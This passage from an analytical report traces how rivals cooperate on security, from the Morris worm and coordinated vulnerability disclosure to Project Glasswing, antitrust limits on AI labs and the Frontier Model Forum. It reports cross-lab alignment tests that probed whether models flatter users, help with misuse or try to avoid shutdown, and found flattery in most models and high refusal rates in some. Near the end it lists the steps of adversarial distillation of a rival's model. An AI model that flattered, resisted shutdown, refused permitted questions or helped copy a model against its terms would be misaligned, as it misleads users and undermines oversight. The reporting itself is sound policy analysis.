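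That safeguard depends on members being free to decide, and new laws may reduce that freedom. BSR thought legal pressure could lead companies to act on every item they received, or discourage them from taking part. In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, will be able to order platforms to use approved technology against terrorist and child abuse content once ministers have set accuracy standards and the technology has been accredited. Hash matching is also spreading, as Douek expected, though in this case a regulator is responsible. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommended that certain platforms use it to find intimate pictures shared without consent.

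## When do rivals work together on security flaws?

A flaw in widely used software endangers its vendor, any competitor that uses the same code, and the public. Unlike a platform, which can earn money from scam ads, a vendor gains nothing from a flaw and may lose customers after an attack, so safety is also in its commercial interest. Rivals have developed fixes together, sometimes in secret, but they have argued for decades over who should learn of a flaw first and how long to wait before telling everyone else.

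### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it, but they struggled to share the fix because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

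DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded the network, responded quickly. Two of its officials proposed a permanent team, according to Communications of the ACM, and by 14 November the agency had agreed to set one up at Carnegie Mellon University. The team's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) still handles flaws that affect several vendors. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could keep enough expertise to cope with so many different systems.

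The government paid for CERT/CC, and most of the worm's victims were universities and laboratories, so it is unclear whether vendors would have created such a body themselves. But CERT/CC gave them a neutral go-between, which they later used when they had to fix the same flaw at the same time.

### The quarrel over full disclosure

At first, CERT/CC passed reports to vendors privately and published nothing until a fix was ready. Many of the people who found flaws thought this secrecy let vendors do nothing. From 1993 they posted their findings on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, said it forced vendors to act and let administrators test their own systems. It also gave criminals the same information. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise and began publishing flaws 45 days after it received a report, whether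 or not the vendor had a fix.

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's web-server software. After Nimda, the consultancy Gartner advised badly affected companies to consider a competitor's product. Seven weeks later, Microsoft and five security firms (BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, @stake and Internet Security Systems) announced a coalition against full disclosure, as Poulsen reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (2001). Members who found a flaw would withhold the details useful to attackers for 30 days. Microsoft blamed full disclosure for the worms, but it also risked losing customers.

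The plan let members share details of the flaws with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called the group "an information cartel", because security firms would look better to customers if the public knew less. Marc Maiffret, whose company eEye had found some of the most serious flaws in Microsoft's server software, said the plan would spare Microsoft embarrassment.

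The coalition became the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), which announced itself in September 2002 with new members including Oracle and Symantec. According to eWeek's *Security Group Solidifying Battle Plans*, legal and intellectual-property questions had slowed its founding. eWeek's *Security Group Comes Out of the Shadows* reported that the group tried to answer Levy with a code of conduct that banned members from exchanging information about flaws that were not yet public.

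Security firms get publicity from publishing dramatic flaws, and OIS members agreed to give up some of that publicity. But outsiders could still publish freely, and members who broke the agreement faced no penalty beyond what OIS called the court of public opinion. The group released its guidelines in July 2003. Microsoft's Scott Culp argued that they put more pressure on vendors, because they gave researchers options if a vendor stalled (eWeek's *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*). Few independent researchers agreed. By 2004 many saw OIS as a lobbying group that wanted to write its rules into law, though its members denied this (Fisher 2004, *OIS Fights Internet Danger*). OIS faded away, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for disclosing flaws in 2014.

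### How coordinated disclosure works

Most large vendors and researchers now follow some form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the affected vendors privately so that fixes are ready when a flaw becomes public. It usually goes as follows:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, or to CERT/CC if several vendors' products may share it.
2. The vendor reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. If there is a coordinator, it looks for other affected vendors and tells them.
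3. The vendors write and test fixes, known as patches. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until an agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo.
4. On that date the vendors release their patches and publish a notice. The notice gives the flaw a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same problem.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, often some weeks later, so that users have time to install the patch.

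Attackers can find clues to a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched. If two competitors' products share a flaw and one company releases its patch early, it protects its own customers but exposes its rival's. An embargo therefore depends on every vendor waiting until the slowest has a patch ready.

Without a deadline, the slowest vendor might take years to fix a flaw. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's software and other companies'. It gives each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft manager, Chris Betz, complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with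 a patch almost ready. Since 2021, Project Zero has normally waited 30 days after a patch to publish the details if the vendor met the deadline.

Google did not need its competitors' consent to impose its 90-day rule on them. By its own count, vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, though they may have become faster for other reasons too. By 2026 Anthropic was describing 90 days as the industry's longstanding convention, so Google's rule has spread further than the guidelines OIS negotiated.

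### Does the threat of publication make vendors faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. For example, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of finishing its patch each day would take 100 days on average. If publication raised that chance to 2.5 percent, the average would fall to 40 days.

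Vendors also responded faster to more serious flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC published the flaw.

The estimate measures the effect of publication better than the effect of the threat to publish. A vendor that expects CERT/CC to publish on day 45 has a reason to finish its patch by day 44, and a comparison of patching speeds before and after publication would miss that effort. The estimate may therefore understate the threat's effect. But publishing early leaves users exposed until the patch arrives, so a faster patch does not prove that they are safer.

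Rivals can also speed up each other's patching without any agreement. In a second study from 2010, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Telang and two other colleagues looked at flaws that several vendors shared. Vendors patched faster when more of their competitors had the same flaw, and also when more companies in other markets had it. One company's patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, and customers can see which vendors are late.

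### Four emergencies

In early 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky stumbled on a design flaw in DNS, the internet's directory, that could have let criminals send people to fake websites. Many vendors' products had the flaw. On 31 March, sixteen people, including engineers from Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Many had flown in without knowing why, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet We Have a Problem*. They chose a stopgap that would hide the exact nature of the flaw, and agreed to release it at the same time because attackers study patches (MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*).

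CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors, and patches for all the major platforms came out on 8 July. Kaminsky had wanted another month of secrecy so that people could install them, but the details leaked on 21 July and attack code appeared two days later, according to a timeline from CircleID. The vendors had kept the flaw secret for more than three months. Kaminsky later said that he should have told more people, according to CNET's *The man who changed Internet security* (2008). Because the flaw was in the shared design, a vendor could hardly advertise its own product as the safe one, and the fix took no business from any of them.

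The Conficker worm began to spread through Windows computers in November 2008, although Microsoft had released a patch the month before. Each day, infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses. Researchers worked out the addresses in advance, and volunteers began registering them before the worm's creators could. On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, that included AOL, the competing security firms Symantec and F-Secure, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. When a new version of the worm was due to start using 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April, the group persuaded domain registries around the world to block them.

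The group largely kept the worm's creators from using their network of infected computers, though later versions of the worm could also pass updates directly between those computers. The group never managed to clean the computers, and millions stayed infected for years. It could block addresses with help from a limited number of registries, but cleaning up required millions of owners to act, and many of them noticed nothing wrong.

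On 7 April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web. Attackers could have used it to steal passwords. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its backers, including Amazon, Cisco, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. By the end of May the initiative had agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

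The companies had been free riding for years, probably without thinking about it. They started paying 17 days after the announcement because the flaw affected their own services and the cost was trivial to them. They had not all received the same warning, though. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, had patched its servers before the announcement, while Yahoo was still exposed the day after.

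On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in how modern chips keep one program's data from another. Other researchers found the same problems independently. The repairs required changes to chips, operating systems and cloud services, so the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had time to prepare, but press reports forced the companies to publish on 3 January.

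Smaller cloud companies such as DigitalOcean and Joyent learned about the flaws at about the same time as the public, and several set up a group to share what they knew. Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed the government's response team, US-CERT, because it had no sign that anyone had used the flaws in an attack. CERT/CC did not know in advance either. Its first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice.

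The embargo included the world's largest cloud companies, which compete with each other, but left out their smaller competitors, so the large companies' customers were safer. The large companies need not have intended this advantage, because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each party had a 1 percent chance of leaking, 16 parties would keep the secret about 85 percent of the time and 150 parties only 22 percent. But the DNS vendors kept their secret among about 150 parties, so the chip companies could probably have told a few more cloud companies and CERT/CC without much risk.

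### Free riding on other firms' warnings

Companies can also share what they learn about attacks, as banks do through FS-ISAC. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that a company can reach the same level of security for less money if others share what they know. But each company would rather receive information than give it, so sharing tends to break down without some incentive.

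In a simplified example, companies A and B each need protection worth 100. If one shares its information, the other benefits from a quarter of the first company's spending.

| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share | 80 | 80 |
| Only A shares | 100 | 75 |

If both share, each spends 80 and gets another 20 from its partner. If B stops sharing, A has to spend 100 again, while B gets 25 from A and can cut its spending to 75. A then has no reason to keep sharing, and if it stops too, both spend 100.

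Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, which included competition for customers, sharing and spending on security reinforced each other, and when one company did more, the other had reason to do more too. Sharing was worth more to larger companies and in more competitive industries, where customers can easily switch. The two models differ mainly in whether a partner's information replaces a company's own spending or makes that spending more useful.

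A list of suspicious web addresses can save a company the work of compiling its own, so free riding is a real danger. But news of a flaw in a company's own product is useless until the company writes a patch, so it cannot leave the work to others. This may be why vendors have patched shared flaws together more reliably than they have paid for shared code or exchanged everyday warnings. Fear of lawsuits also discouraged sharing, and Congress tried to address this with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Members of the Frontier Model Forum now share information about flaws in AI models.

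### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other companies to build models with similar abilities before long, so it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software first. The eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Google competes with Anthropic to build the most capable models, and Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using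 the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

More than 40 other organisations got access at the start. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access as well (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

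By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because companies often patch their own products without saying how they found the flaws. Anthropic does publish a count for the open-source projects that it scans itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives the figures for 2 November:

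| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Share of those checked that were valid | 94.2 percent |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched by the projects | 629 |

Projects had therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and fewer than 2 percent of all the flaws it had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used a lower figure, 217, and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains that 217 covers only the findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while 629 includes every flaw for which a project has released a patch. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it has an interest in the argument.

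Its complaint about quality has some support. The 94.2 percent figure covers only the findings that outside firms checked, and it counts duplicates as valid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they were not security flaws. They confirmed six, all minor, and had not finished assessing the other nine. Anthropic says people are the bottleneck. By October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It then let projects ask for scans and check the results themselves, which moved much of the work to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down in May.

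Glasswing looks more like one firm's programme than cooperation among rivals. Anthropic chose the partners, set the security requirements and fixed the price they would pay once the credits ran out. Partners agreed to share information with each other only as far as they were able, which puts them at the second step of the five-step scale. Anthropic alone decided to withhold the model, so its competitors gave up nothing. OpenAI was not among the launch partners and set up its own programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but in October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of its own access scheme instead.

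A separate organisation, Akrites, is closer to real cooperation. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June 2026, eleven weeks after Glasswing, and its founders included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. By then maintainers were receiving the same reports from many sources. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds had called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL rose from about nine a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

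Akrites was designed to give maintainers a single point of contact, remove duplicates and help write patches. Each member contributes one to ten engineers and pays a fee. Poireault reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026) that the main platform builds on software from CERT/CC. In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the members also promised to fix important code that nobody maintains.

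The companies had a direct interest in this work because their own products contain the same open-source code. But companies announced at least five separate projects of this kind, including Akrites, within about two months. Another, Athena, also tries to remove duplicates and group reports for maintainers, so they could still hear about the same flaw from more than one coalition.

Companies outside Akrites will also benefit from its patches, as they did from OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Paying members receive benefits based on their membership tier, the kind of selective incentive Olson thought large groups needed.

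## Has antitrust law kept rivals from cooperating?

Rivals who fail to cooperate often blame antitrust law. A music executive did so when the record labels could not settle on one format, and AI companies now give the same reason for not cooperating more on safety. The law forbids some of what the AI companies have discussed, but it allows most of the cooperation in the earlier cases. Card networks, email providers and online platforms set up joint efforts without an antitrust exemption.

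### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts sort agreements between competitors into two groups. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se". Two bakeries that fix the price of bread break the law even if the price is fair. Agreements to limit output usually belong in this group too, because baking less bread also raises its price. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. This rule would probably allow two bakeries to share a delivery van.

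A court can decline to condemn an agreement outright and still strike it down. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered a cap on televised college football games. It said it ordinarily condemned output limits outright, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things in order to play each other. The Court still struck down the cap under that test.

Arguing that an agreement protects public safety may not help either. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the Court would not consider the argument that it was too dangerous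 in one industry.

Legal risk grows roughly with the depth of cooperation on the five-step scale. Rivals may talk, although a plaintiff can later use their meetings as evidence of a deal. They can usually share technical information safely, but not prices or launch dates. A common standard can cause trouble if it shuts out a competitor, and joint enforcement can look like a boycott. Mutual restraint comes closest to what the Sherman Act was written to stop.

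Price-fixers can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an illegal six-month pause in AI development had cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month. Their losses would total $120 million and the damages $360 million, all of which they could collect from any one of the companies involved. Forbidding a phone call to a competitor carries no such risk, so company lawyers tend to forbid it.

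### The cybersecurity precedent

Banks had exchanged warnings of computer attacks through FS-ISAC since 1999, and in 2000 the Justice Department told a research institute for electricity companies that it did not intend to challenge a similar exchange. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that some companies still hesitated to share such information because their lawyers had warned them of antitrust risk. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

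The statement could not stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing. Twenty months later, in December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats, or by helping each other, for cybersecurity purposes. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security, argues that the Act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law far clearer. If so, companies had mostly been afraid because the law was unclear.

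Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to last ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that builds a sharing programme on the Act therefore has to consider that it may lapse again. The Act covers ordinary cyber threats but not, for example, an AI model that evades its developer's controls.

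In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies judged joint projects and said the agencies would not normally challenge a project whose members together held 20 percent or less of the market. A group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would very likely have exceeded that share, so the labs mainly lost an explanation of the rules rather than protection from a challenge. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement, and several research groups have urged them to address AI.

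### How a lawsuit closed an advertisers' alliance

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) closed before any court had ruled on it. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large brands, founded it in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content, such as terrorism and hate speech, so that brands could use the same terms with every platform to describe what they did not want their advertisements to appear beside. Each advertiser still decided where to spend its money.

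Many advertisers left Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, of organising boycotts. On 6 August X sued the federation and several of its members, including Unilever and Mars, for conspiring to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Within days the federation closed GARM, saying the allegations had drained its limited resources.

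X later dropped Unilever from the case and added other companies, including Nestlé and Lego. In March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the lawsuit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. The FTC had meanwhile taken up the same complaint, and in June 2025 it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic only on condition that Omnicom would not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics.

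A weak lawsuit can therefore end an alliance if the alliance is small and its members can do without it. GARM was also more exposed than most groups in the earlier cases because its standards affected which companies got paid.

### Could AI labs lawfully agree to pause?

A coordinated pause raises the hardest legal question, because competitors would be agreeing not to improve or release their products. In 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops work on it, the other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once agreed safety thresholds are met.

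The legal risk depends on who promises what to whom:

| Design | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
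| The labs sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court could condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| A law requires every lab to stop at a certain threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Labs need notification, inspections and penalties to trust each other during a pause, but these features would also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement. A modern lawyer would worry about the New York clearing house's audits and expulsions for the same reason.

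Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled. Even if they expected to win, they would still consider the risk of years of litigation, including lawsuits by states that need not follow federal policy.

### The bill of July 2026

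On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect some of this cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could work on together:

- theft, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), weaponisation or covert development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by organisations they control, if it significantly threatens national security
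- substantial help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or greatly helps other AI to improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak protection against unauthorised access, if this creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries

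The fourth risk would cover some alignment work, such as research on models that deceive their evaluators. Research on models that merely flatter users or give them bad medical advice would probably fall outside the list.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about a listed risk, as long as they do not fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or swap price information. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and describing the restriction. They would not need to wait for approval. The notice would stay confidential, so the public might not learn of a pause from it.

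A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. This could be difficult because a lab that helps its rivals stop a Chinese company from copying their models also protects its own sales, and a plaintiff could argue that sales were a substantial motive. The exemption is also a defence that a company raises after it is sued, so a company might still have to go through a lawsuit even if the exemption helped it win. Even if a company proved its good faith, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct, but would have to show that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

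An earlier version, which Schiff and Banks filed on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026), was narrower. It protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the later bill protects the agreement to delay itself. The senators' press release, Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), was mostly about Chinese espionage and did not mention delays.

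The Senate left the amendment pending, so members could still take it up later. By mid-September the legislation had gone into a defence bill, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. But Claims Journal said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, and in mid-November a business lobby was still asking antitrust experts whether Congress should create an exemption at all.

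### Obstacle or excuse?

Just Security's article makes the fullest case that the law deters useful cooperation. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they have a stake in the answer. They report that employees of leading labs often say off the record that in-house lawyers block contact with other labs. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

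The existing ways to get legal certainty are also slow. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered joint projects from triple damages, but it suits formal ventures and would not help a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another lab the same day.

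Critics suspect the labs of wanting shelter from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down can spend less on development and worry less about a competitor's next release. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, makes a milder objection in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law already gives the labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

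The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous views from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought antitrust officials had neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety, and cited the engineers' case.

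In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether AI labs needed an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver and had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

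Three days after Lehane spoke, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs describe the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A lab could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to discuss the law in public.

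The case may fail, since executives who publicly agree that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised each other anything. But it shows that fear of being sued is realistic, though that fear has not stopped all cooperation. A month before Schiff and Banks introduced their bill, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped found Akrites, which pools engineers to fix open-source software. Fixing a shared flaw does not take any product off the market, so it carries little antitrust risk.

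Antitrust law probably explains some of the silence between the labs' researchers, but much less of their failure to slow down. Any lab could have legally paused on its own. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no lab paused, because each expected the others to carry on. The plan for restricted music players failed for much the same reason. In both cases, an antitrust exemption would have removed a legal risk but left the commercial reason to keep going.

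In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate their defence against distillation by outsiders. But when AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration called the request "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

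## Did model copying unite AI labs faster than safety did?

The leading AI developers have used one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, to deal with two dangers. Criminals could use their models to build weapons or break into computers, which would mostly hurt the public. Other companies can copy the models cheaply, which takes sales from the developers. Because the same companies and forum dealt with both, this comparison is closer to a controlled test than any of the earlier cases. The members took 20 months to agree to share information about misuse and dangerous capabilities. For copying, the delay was anything from under two months to more than two years, depending on which event is counted as the start.

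### From a promise to an agreement

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included sharing information about risks and setting up or joining a forum to develop common safety practices. Five days later those four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined. The four founders must have planned it while they were still negotiating with the government, so political pressure is a likelier trigger than any loss they had suffered.

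Sharing information took much longer. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed. The agreement is voluntary, and it covers three kinds of information:

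- flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including details of who may be responsible
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

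Companies shared some information before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped alert researchers at other companies. The 20 months therefore measure how long the members took to set up a formal channel.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had used the information-sharing channel to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used it to write guidance about prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no count of reports or contributing companies, and no example of a flaw fixed as a result. Lantern, the child-protection scheme, does publish counts, though they are hard to interpret.

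The update also does not mention models that deceive their developers or resist correction, though "model autonomy" might cover some of this. The Forum's other work has a similar emphasis. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists ten issue briefs from February 2025 to July 2026. Five concern biological and similar weapons. Only one, on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, deals mainly with detecting models that misbehave. Companies may find jailbreaks easier to share because a jailbreak reveals little about how they train their models.

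### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further on alignment without the Forum. In early summer 2025 they agreed to run their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse or try to avoid being shut down. It found that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

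In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more false answers.

Each company wrote its own tests, so the results don't give a fair ranking. The exercise revealed little of commercial value, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Still, two competitors published some findings unflattering to themselves, with no obvious new law or shared loss to prompt them. This is some evidence that rivals don't need a commercial threat to cooperate, although the exercise involved only two companies and did not commit either to fix anything.

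### How to copy a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the output of a stronger one, the "teacher". Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained that companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation uses another company's model against its terms, and it usually works like this:

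1. The copier opens many accounts, often through resellers that hide its identity.
2. It sends the teacher large numbers of prompts on the skills it wants, such as writing code, and saves the answers.
3. It tries to obtain the teacher's reasoning as well. Companies usually hide most of this, so the copier may ask the model to explain, step by step, how someone could have reached a given answer.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.
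5. It asks the teacher to grade the student's work, and rewards the student for high grades.

The last step is useful because some work is hard to grade. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of converting a whole program to another programming language while keeping every feature. A weak model can't tell whether the result is correct, so a copier gains a lot from using a strong model to judge it.

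Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, does not reproduce the original exactly. It also requires chips, engineers and other data, whereas someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would have the model itself.

### From R1 to the disclosures

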